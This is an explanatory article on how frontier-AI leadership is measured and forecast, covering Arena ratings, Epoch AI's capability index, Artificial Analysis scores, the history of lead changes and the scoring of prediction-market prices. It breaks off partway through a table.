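# Forecasting which company or country leads frontier AI

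## What does it mean to lead frontier AI?

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. Most frontier models today are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. Only a few developers build them. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Researchers compare the models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark may contain school arithmetic, programming tasks or research mathematics, and a model's score is usually the share of problems it gets right.

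Governments want to know in advance whether their own country's developers will stay ahead, because decisions about export controls on chips and public spending on research rest partly on the answer. Investors want to know which company customers will choose. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) follows one popular leaderboard for the bank's clients and warns them that the differences between first and tenth place are often statistically insignificant. People who plan for safety tend to ask how long rivals would need to catch up with the leader, because a developer with a rival two weeks behind can't delay a model by two months for extra tests and expect to stay ahead.

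None of them can get an answer until they fix a measure, a date and a set of eligible models. The choice of eligible models can account for most of a lead. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on a composite of tests run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Customers could not use that model at the time, and the best one they could use was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 56, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported. Anthropic therefore led by five points with Claude Fable 5 in the set and by one point without it. Models that developers have built but not released raise the same problem more severely. Scores also depend on a model's settings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on a later version of that composite when it reasons at maximum length before answering, and 43 at its lowest setting, according to Artificial Analysis.

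Here, the leader is the company or country whose best model ranks first on a stated measure at a stated date. If the leading company releases a better model, it sets a new record, but the leader changes only when a different company or country moves into first place.

### How three measures produce a ranking

Arena, a public leaderboard earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, needs no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor picks the better reply. By 22 November 2026 the board for text held 9.2 million votes on 427 models, according to Arena (2026). Counting wins would be unfair, since a model can win often by meeting weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. Each model *i* gets a rating *R*, and the method assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j*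 depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

The computer then searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes as probable as possible. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning, a 100-point advantage means 64%, and 400 points mean 91%. (The 400 is a convention from chess ratings. It stretches the scale without affecting the order.)

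By the same formula, most leads are small. On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A seven-point lead means a 51% chance that a visitor prefers the first model. With direct votes alone, it would take roughly 10,000 votes between the two for a 51% win rate to be two standard errors above 50%. Votes against shared opponents also help, so fewer direct votes are needed in practice, but leads of a few points are fragile.

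The votes have biases too, and Arena adjusts for some of them. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it converts into two-model comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that visitors in these chats favoured the reply on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit so that neither would distort the ratings. The adjusted ratings still measure preference, on whatever prompts visitors choose to type.

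The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from benchmark results. Its maker, the research institute Epoch AI, says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years: the strong models all get nearly full marks and the test no longer separates them. A ranking that spans several years has to join old tests to new ones. The ECI does this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together:

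$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, which becomes its ECI score, and *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The slope α is how sharply results on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, with a benchmark in place of the second contestant.

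For example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. GPT-4's scores link the first two tests and GPT-5's link the last two, so the fit can place all three on one scale. It can then place models on that scale even if they never took the same test.

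The formula doesn't fix the units, since anyone could shift or stretch all the capabilities and difficulties together, adjust the slopes, and get the same predictions. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. As Epoch AI says, an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points was associated with about a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time.

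Epoch AI rates a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, and it gives each score a 90% interval. These intervals are wide compared with the gaps between the top models. In the table published with Epoch AI's analysis of the trend, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two weeks older, scores 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3), so the intervals overlap. Scores can also move a little when new results enter the fit, even for a model with no new results of its own. Developers can also tune models to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) do this more aggressively, in which case the index understates the gap between those models and closed ones.

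The third measure is arithmetically the simplest. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under common conditions and chooses the weights. AA-Briefcase is one of the evaluations with the largest weight, 15%. In it, models work through business projects that would take weeks, and judges compare the results in pairs. This produces a rating like Arena's, which Artificial Analysis converts to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A model that gains 100 rating points on AA-Briefcase therefore gains 0.75 of a point on the index.

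The index differs from the ECI mainly in how it weights benchmarks. The ECI's weights come from a statistical fit, while Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand, and some of them reflect its judgement of what a good model should do. For instance, it gives 5% of the index to the rate at which a model avoids making up answers. Someone who cares more about coding than about invented facts could reasonably choose other weights and get a different ranking.

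### The same month on three boards

In September 2026 OpenAI led on one of these measures and Anthropic on the other two.

Epoch AI's *Models*, a database of models and their scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, first on the ECI with 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released two days earlier, is second with 164. Intervals for earlier models are three to five points wide, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that Astra is more capable.

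First place on Artificial Analysis' index changed twice in September. On 3 September, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted results in which Astra scored 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then moved to version 4.3 of the index, which has harder tests, and by 9 September the two models were level at 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). One added test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, gives models long tasks at a computer's command line. Astra scored 59.1% on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, according to Artificial Analysis. The test has a weight of 10%, so that difference accounts for 0.7 of a point on the index. Later in the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which took first place alone. A question asked on 1 September about who would lead the index that month would have needed to specify the day and the version.

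Anthropic led Arena for the month. Its Claude Fable 5 scored 1,506 on the text board on 20 September, the highest among the models Arena listed as having the best score for their price. Any higher-scoring model with a known price would have been on that list. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was one point behind, although it dates from February and the ECI's top ten includes no model from before March. GPT-6 Astra shows the reverse pattern, ranking lower in visitors' votes than on benchmarks. On 22 November it was fifteenth in the text board's software category, 22 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon (Arena, 2026). By the formula above, visitors would still prefer Astra's answer to Carbon's about 47% of the time.

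My best guess is that this happens because many everyday prompts are easy for every model near the top, so tone and presentation decide the vote, while the ECI gives most weight to tests that the models still fail.

Arena's boards differ for similar reasons. According to Arena, Google led the text board in November, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking of coding agents with a score of 1,487, more than 100 points ahead of the next model.

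Which company leads depends as much on the date as on the measure. Arena added Gemini 4 Argon to its text board on 30 September, and Google was in first place at the end of October. Such quick turnover is fairly new. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and according to Epoch AI, no model since has led for as long.

The answer is steadier for countries than for companies. All ten of the highest entries on the ECI belong to OpenAI or Anthropic, and American companies held first place on the other two measures throughout September, so the United States led on all three.

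### Score gap, lag, and two kinds of question

The score gap is the difference in points between the leader's best model and a follower's on the same date. The lag is the time between when the leader first reaches a score and when the follower does. People often convert one into the other. The top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 2 points looks like a lag of 2/14 of a year, or about seven weeks.

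For OpenAI and Anthropic in September, that conversion goes badly wrong. These are the release dates of the first model from each company to reach a given score, using the whole-number scores in Epoch AI's database:

| ECI score | OpenAI | Anthropic | Who was earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 162 | 23 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 47 days |
| 163 | 3 September 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Anthropic, by 86 days |
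| 164 | 3 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, by 2 days |
| 166 | 3 September 2026 | none listed | OpenAI |

OpenAI led by 2 points. But Anthropic had reached its own best score, 164, two days before OpenAI reached it, so the lag at 164 was minus two days. Scores jump when companies release models, so when two companies are this close, whether the lag is positive or negative depends on the score chosen. The lag is a better measure for a company further behind, because the leader passed all of that company's scores long ago. Even then, using the trend to convert a score gap into a time lag is approximate, because it assumes that the leader's score rose steadily.

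"Which company will rank first on Arena's text board on 31 December?" is a particular-event question, meaning that one named outcome settles it. The average lag of the followers is an aggregate quantity, which summarises many models or developers. A small error can change the answer to a particular-event question while barely changing an aggregate. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 should have scored 167 on the ECI instead of 164, an error only slightly larger than the published intervals suggest. Anthropic would then lead instead of OpenAI, while the average score of the top ten models would rise from 161.4 to 161.7.

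This means that a forecaster can understand the field quite well and still name the wrong leader. It doesn't prove that aggregates are easier to forecast, because an average can drift for reasons that nobody foresaw, and a company with a large enough lead is easy to pick.

### Reading a price and scoring a forecast

Many forecasts of who will lead on a given date come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if Google ranks first and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it for 60 cents, while a trader who puts the chance at 50% would rather sell at that price. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and readers take the price at which the two balance as the market's probability.

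DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the exchange Polymarket gave Google a 97.25% chance and Anthropic a 1.45% chance of holding first place on Arena's text board at the end of that month. DeFi Rate promotes betting apps, but it takes these figures from the exchanges' own data. The second decimal deserves little trust, because the last trade may be old and buyers and sellers can quote prices some way apart, so the "probability" depends on which price one reads. The probability also applies only to the exact contract. In September, Polymarket's contract on companies paid out for Anthropic, while every contract on a named model at the rival exchange Kalshi settled as "No".

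One forecast can hardly be right or wrong if it says 70%. To grade many of them, forecasters use the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *p* is the probability given to company *i*, and *o* is 1 if that company led and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose only companies A and B can lead, and a forecaster gives A 80% and B 20%. If A leads, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If B leads, it is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. A forecaster who says 50% for each gets 0.5 whatever happens. (Some authors count only one of the two squares on a yes-or-no question, which halves all these numbers.)

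The score rewards honesty. If A's true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

$$2q(1-p)^2 + 2(1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. At that point it equals 2*q*(1 − *q*), and no forecaster can expect to do better without more information. When A's true chance is 95%, this floor is 0.095. When the two companies are level it is 0.5, so a poor average score may come from bad forecasters or from a close race.

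Forecasts of a lag need a different measure, usually the error in months, and an error of two months can't be compared directly with a Brier score of 0.3. To compare the forecasts fairly, we have to measure how much each one improves on a simple baseline, such as the assumption that the current leader or lag will not change.

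## How often has the lead changed hands?

In July 2026 Epoch AI published a study of how long each model had held first place on the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models led, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, the second-longest time after GPT-4.

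The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for how long GPT-4 led. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. The second explanation depends on which company replaced which, because a company can also end its own model's lead by releasing a better one.

The table below lists every model that beat all earlier scores when it was released. All but the last two rows use the scores and dates that Epoch AI published with its trend analysis of 1 September 2026. The whole-number scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from Epoch AI's database.

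| Took first place | Model | Company | ECI (90% interval) | Days in first place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 38 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 (fixed) | 84 |
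| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | 96 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 104 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 (146.0–151.3) | 58 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 (fixed) | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 42 |
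| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 47 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 84 |
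| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 164 | 2 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 166 | – |

(The July study gives o1 98 days and this table gives it 104. The difference comes from the date of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google announced on 25 March 2025 and which the September data put at 31 March.)

This table lists each model by release date but uses the score that Epoch AI calculated later, with results from benchmarks that in some cases didn't exist when the model was released. Nobody could have seen these rankings at the time.

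### Counting companies instead of models

After GPT-4, 19 models set a new record. Nine of them came from the company that already held the record, so the lead changed hands ten times. Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI three times and Google did so twice, and OpenAI was the next to lead each time. Anthropic and Google have never taken the lead directly from each other.

This makes companies' leads longer than models' leads. The median model after GPT-4 led for 48 days in this table, close to Epoch AI's seven weeks, while the median company lead over the same period was 84 days. OpenAI's longest lead since the start of 2024 lasted 216 days and spanned four models, from o3 to GPT-5 Pro. Competition did get fiercer after GPT-4, but the seven-week median overstates the change, because half of the models' leads ended when the same company released a better model.

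The share of days for each company follows from adding up its runs between 14 March 2023 and 3 September 2026:

| Company | Runs in first place (days) | Total | Share since March 2023 | Share since 29 February 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 352 + 72 + 200 + 216 + 180 | 1,020 | 80% | 73% |
| Anthropic | 40 + 84 + 86 | 210 | 17% | 23% |
| Google | 16 + 23 | 39 | 3% | 4% |
| All | | 1,269 | 100% | 100% |

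The last column leaves out GPT-4's 352 days, so OpenAI's share in that column is 668 of 917 days. Using the earlier date for Gemini 2.5 Pro would lower it to 662 days, or 72%.

A forecaster who answered "OpenAI" to every question about the ECI would therefore have been right on almost three days in four, even without GPT-4's long run. The persistence forecast, which predicts that the current leader will still lead at some later date, did worse. With that date set 90 days ahead, it was right on 541 of the 917 days since 29 February 2024, or 59%. Each short interruption makes this forecast wrong twice. When Google led for 16 days in spring 2025, the forecast was wrong for those 16 days, and it was wrong for another 16 days in the summer because it predicted Google when OpenAI was back in front.

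A forecaster who gave OpenAI a 100% chance each day since February 2024 would have had an average Brier score of 0.54. Giving OpenAI 73%, Anthropic 23% and Google 4% each day would have averaged 0.42, and giving the three equal chances would have averaged 0.67. The 73/23/4 forecast relies on hindsight, because nobody knew in advance what share of days each company would lead. Always picking OpenAI relies on it less, since OpenAI had led throughout the previous year.

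The 73% is less reliable than you would expect from 917 days of data, because those days include only ten changes of leader. A few different release dates would have changed the share a lot. OpenAI's share was fairly stable over the period (70% in the last year of the count), but Anthropic led for the final 86 days before Astra, so a forecaster who always picked OpenAI would have been wrong all summer.

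The count also covers only models that Epoch AI has scored. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partner organisations were already using it before any public release. Epoch AI's July data list an early version of that model but give it no ECI score. If it was better than GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic rather than OpenAI had the most capable model for some or all of the 47 days that the table gives to GPT-5.5 Pro.

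Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since September, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but these can't change the long-run share by much. OpenAI's share of days in first place since March 2023 would be 82% if it led every day from 3 September to 4 December 2026, and 75% if it lost the lead immediately and didn't regain it.

The lead has never passed from one country to another, though Epoch AI has at times listed Google DeepMind, the Google unit that builds Gemini, under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

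### Would the same guess have worked on Arena?

Arena's top rank has a patchier public history than the ECI, and the scattered dated reports don't support a count by day. They do allow a few comparisons:

| Date | First on Arena's text board | First on the ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 November 2025 | xAI | OpenAI |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Google |
| 20 September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |

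The two rows for 2025 come from Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* (2026), which is written like a novel, so its details deserve some caution. It reports that xAI's Grok 4.1 reached first place with a record 1,483 points and that Google's Gemini 3 passed it within a day with 1,501. An 18-point lead means visitors would prefer Gemini 3's answer to Grok 4.1's about 53% of the time.

OpenAI led Arena on none of these dates, nor at the end of October 2026 or on 22 November, when Google was first. Five dates, two of them a day apart, are too few to estimate how often OpenAI led, and they all fall in the last 13 months, so they don't cover 2023 or 2024. But they are enough to show that always guessing "OpenAI" would have worked poorly for Arena in this period, and that the 73% applies to the ECI and not to frontier AI in general. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is further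 evidence, since it ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second when OpenAI released the model in November.

xAI appears in Arena's history and never in the ECI's, although it came close. Its Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025, when OpenAI's o3-pro held the record with 147.5.

### When a new estimate changes the leader

Each refit of the ECI can move old scores. In July 2026, for example, Epoch AI had just added 13 benchmarks to its collection, and seven of them fed into the index. Epoch AI says the scores rarely move enough to shuffle the rankings significantly. At the very top, though, a small movement can be enough to replace one company with another, and this has happened at least twice:

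| Edition of the ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early edition, models to December 2025 | **153.99** | 152.03 | – | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | 160 | **161** |
| July 2026 | 153.43 | **153.75** | **161.29** | 161.00 |
| September 2026 | 153.06 | **153.31** | 161.71 | **162.48** |

(Bold marks the higher score of each pair.)

In the early edition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost two points ahead of GPT-5.2. By July, GPT-5.2 was 0.3 points ahead. It had gained 1.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro had lost 0.6, long after both models' release. A change of method may be part of the reason. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*, Epoch AI used to score each model's settings separately but now takes the model's strongest result across all of them. Epoch AI also used to give GPT-5.2 and the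 more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro a single score. It now scores them separately, and the Pro version holds the record in the long table above.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have swapped places twice. ProPakistani reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Epoch AI announced that it had set a new record by one point. In the July edition GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.29, so the study of time at the top called it the current leader. By September Claude Fable 5 led again, by 0.77. GPT-5.5 Pro had started lower, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart* gives its first score, from April, as 159.

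The company leading the ECI at the end of June was Anthropic according to the June data, OpenAI according to the July data, and Anthropic again according to the September data. The July and September data both show 17 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus through June 2026, but the September list includes Claude Fable 5 in place of another model.

### What overlapping intervals mean

The published intervals are wide enough to allow for movements like these. In the early edition GPT-5.2's interval ran from 148.8 to 157.2, and its later score of 153.75 falls well inside it. Among the nine changes of leader up to June 2026, the old and new leaders' intervals are clearly apart only once, when o1-mini passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2024. (The whole of o1-mini's interval lies above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fixed score of 130.)

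An overlap doesn't mean that the two models are equally likely to be better. A rough calculation gives the odds. Suppose the errors in the two scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. A 90% interval then reaches 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the score. If *d* is the score gap between models A and B, and *s* is each model's standard deviation, the probability that A is really more capable is

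$$P(A > B) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

Here are three changes of leader, with the September scores:

| New leader | Previous leader | Score gap | Probability that the new leader was better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | 0.32 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | 2.77 | 96% |
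| Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.77 | 61% |

Gemini 3 Pro's interval overlaps with GPT-5 Pro's by more than a point, but Gemini 3 Pro was very probably the better model on this measure. For the other two lead changes, the odds that the new leader was better are close to even. One of these ended GPT-4's year in the lead. If Claude 3 Opus had scored a third of a point less, GPT-4 would have led until April 2024, for 392 days. The independence assumption probably makes these figures too cautious, because two models tested on many of the same benchmarks will share some errors, which cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. But the formula doesn't account for changes in Epoch AI's methods.

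The company count is more robust than the individual lead changes. If Gemini 3 Pro was really ahead of every version of GPT-5.2, Google would have kept first place until GPT-5.3 Codex arrived in February 2026, and OpenAI's share of days in the lead since February 2024 would fall from 73% to 67%. If GPT-5.5 Pro was really ahead of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI would gain 84 days and its share would rise to 82%. OpenAI has led on most days under either assumption. Question writers asking about a single date can allow for a tie when the scores are this close.

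## How well have prediction markets picked the leading company?

Most bets on who leads frontier AI are settled by Arena's text leaderboard at a fixed time. Polymarket's main contracts are on companies, while Kalshi's monthly contracts are on named models. Both exchanges have run them every month since at least August 2025. In the 15 months to October 2026, Polymarket paid out on Google seven times and on Anthropic eight times, according to DeFi Rate. OpenAI never won, although it led the ECI for most of that time.

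### How a contract picks its winner

Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* sets the terms for its contracts on named models. A contract pays $1 if its model has the best "Rank (UB)" on Arena at 10 a.m. New York time on the chosen date. Arena puts an interval around each rating, and a model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. Kalshi breaks ties by highest Arena score, then by most votes, then by earliest release.

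Polymarket checks the same leaderboard two hours later. In 2025 it paid out on the company with the highest score and broke ties alphabetically, as shown by the terms in *Which company has best AI model end of October?* on Accrue, a site that republishes Polymarket's contracts. For December 2026, Polymarket uses Arena's rank and breaks ties by the score with its hidden decimals, then alphabetically, according to DeFi Rate. Copies of the June 2026 contract differ. Orrery's copy of *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, made on 21 May, has the rank rule, while Accrue's, made on 4 June, has the score rule.

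Suppose Google's best model has 1,506.4 points on Arena and Anthropic's has 1,505.6. Arena would show both scores as 1,506, with overlapping confidence intervals. Visitors would prefer Google's answer to Anthropic's 50.1% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Contract | Who gets paid |
| --- | --- |
| Polymarket, 2025 rules | Anthropic, because the displayed scores are equal and A comes before G |
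| Polymarket, December 2026 rules | Google, by 0.8 of a point |
| Kalshi, monthly | The model with more votes |
| Kalshi, year-end 2025 | Nobody |

The last row comes from Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, which states that every contract settles as "No" if two models tie on Rank (UB). Someone who bought Gemini could therefore have lost even if it finished with the highest score.

Both exchanges also switch off style control in their main contracts. Style control is Arena's adjustment for long replies and heavy formatting, which tend to win votes even when the reasoning is no better. Polymarket has run a parallel series with it switched on. Google won both versions in December 2025, but the prices can differ: in early June 2026 Google stood at 14.5% with style control off and at 18.5% with it on, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*. (Traders had put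 only $23,000 into Google's side of the second contract, so part of that difference may be noise.)

Near-ties hadn't caused trouble by spring 2026. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) notes that the rank and score columns had so far always put the same model first. A more common problem is that Kalshi doesn't list every model. In July, September and October 2026, Kalshi had no contract for the top model, so all its contracts lost, while Polymarket paid out on Anthropic twice and on Google once. In early November 2025, Kalshi's traders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about a 50% chance of winning. Google won that month, but with Gemini 3 Pro, so everyone who had bought Gemini 2.5 Pro lost.

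A forecaster who knows which company and model will win may not know which setting of the model will rank first. On 23 August 2026, Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* had Claude Opus 5 at 53% in its "high" setting and 45% in its "max" setting, so traders were almost certain that Anthropic would win but nearly evenly split on the setting. Kalshi's August contract went to "max". One company can also take both first and second place. In 2025, Google won Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December?* as well as the contract for first place, because the rules rank models and Google had the top two.

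### What traders expected, and when they changed their minds

Writing in the newsletter The Deep View, Kubinec (*Prediction markets*) traced Kalshi's year-end 2025 contract. When it opened in November 2024, traders broadly agreed that OpenAI's ChatGPT would win. In March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, xAI's Grok spent two weeks at 35%, ahead of ChatGPT and Gemini. Gemini then gained slowly before jumping above 91% soon after Google released Gemini 3 in November. Google finished the year in first place, so the last of the contract's three favourites over 13 months was correct.

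Forecasts for nearer dates looked different even early on. On 3 January 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Gemini an 83% chance of leading at the end of that month and ChatGPT 13% (Mousterou, 2025). By 24 May, traders on the play-money site Manifold had Google at 47%, OpenAI at 24%, xAI at 10% and Anthropic at 7% in *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, a contract that follows Kalshi's result.

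OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025) said that day it was unclear whether the model would be enough for OpenAI, which faced growing pressure from rivals. Polymarket's traders were more confident, putting OpenAI's chance of leading at the end of August as high as 73%. GPT-5 reached 32% on Kalshi before Google, the eventual winner, regained the lead in both markets. DeFi Rate dates the peak to the middle of the month but gives no launch-day price, so we can't use it to separate the first reaction from the following week's. The trades listed in Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* are consistent with this rise and fall. One trader bought "No" at 26.8 cents, implying a price of about 73 cents for OpenAI, while others bought "Yes" at 52, 39 and 16 cents.

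Later that year, traders were too confident in Google. Kubinec reported that in late December 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance for the end of June. Google's price for March had risen to 79% by 12 January, when *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* had xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic at 3.6%. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and was first on Arena a day later. It won every month from February to September, including the March and June contracts.

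Traders took a while to believe it. Anthropic opened March at only 54%, with Google at 24%, OpenAI at 12% and xAI at 5.5%, and Google's new Gemini 3.1 Pro was just four points behind on Arena. By mid-April Anthropic was at 93.5% for the end of that month. (DeFi Rate gives March's opening prices for April as well, but the same article has Anthropic at 95% for April before the month had got going, so April's opening price is uncertain.)

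Anthropic's price in the June contract rose from 75% on 21 May to 79.7% on 4 June. On 10 June, a day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it was 91%, according to a panel beside Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 9?*. A day later it was 85%. Lance's *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026) recounts that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to the new model, and that Anthropic withdrew it until 1 July. Traders barely reacted, and two days after the order Anthropic was still at 84% in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of July?*. Kalshi's June contract went to Claude Opus 4.6, which was then almost five months old, so Anthropic didn't need Claude Fable 5 to win that month.

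Prediction markets better foresaw Google's return in the autumn, at least at short range. On 13 October, Polymarket had Google at 70%, Anthropic at 23%, Meta at 3.5% and OpenAI below 1% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). Google won the October market. On 24 November, Google was priced at 97% to win that month and held the top three places on Arena's text board, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. The scores below exclude November because DeFi Rate's list of settled results ends with October.

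Two contracts that settle on 31 December 2026 are still open. Lance reported that on 14 August, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic a 66.2% chance of first place on Arena, OpenAI 14.5% and xAI 9.4%. That left about 10% for all other companies, including Google, which was leading by the end of October. The other contract is on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly rewrite its questions. In late August, traders gave Anthropic close to a 60% chance of first place on its coding average, while a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company Kalshi hadn't listed would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing.

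### Scoring the prices

The June 2026 contract shows how much the date of a forecast matters. In late December Google had 65%, so Anthropic had at most 35%. If it had all of that 35%, the Brier score once Anthropic won was

$$(0.65-0)^2 + (0.35-1)^2 = 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845$$

This is the best case. If traders had spread the 35% evenly over Anthropic and three other companies, the score would have been 1.28. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave five companies 20% each would have scored

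$$(0.2-1)^2 + 4 \times (0.2-0)^2 = 0.80$$

so the December prices did worse than equal odds. By late March the prices for June were 61% for Anthropic, 26% for Google, 7% for OpenAI and 4% for xAI. They score

$$(0.61-1)^2 + 0.26^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.04^2 \approx 0.23$$

A forecast that gives *n* companies equal odds always scores 1 − 1/*n*. Polymarket's June contract named 15 companies, which would make the baseline 0.93, but most of them never had a serious chance, so it is fairer to use five companies, which makes the baseline 0.80.

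The table below scores the other settled contracts with dated prices in the same way. Where only the favourite's price is known, the score is a bound. The persistence forecast gives 100% to the winner of the last monthly contract to settle before the date of the prices, so it scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong.

| Contract and winner | Prices from | Time ahead | Favourite | Winner's price | Brier score | Persistence |
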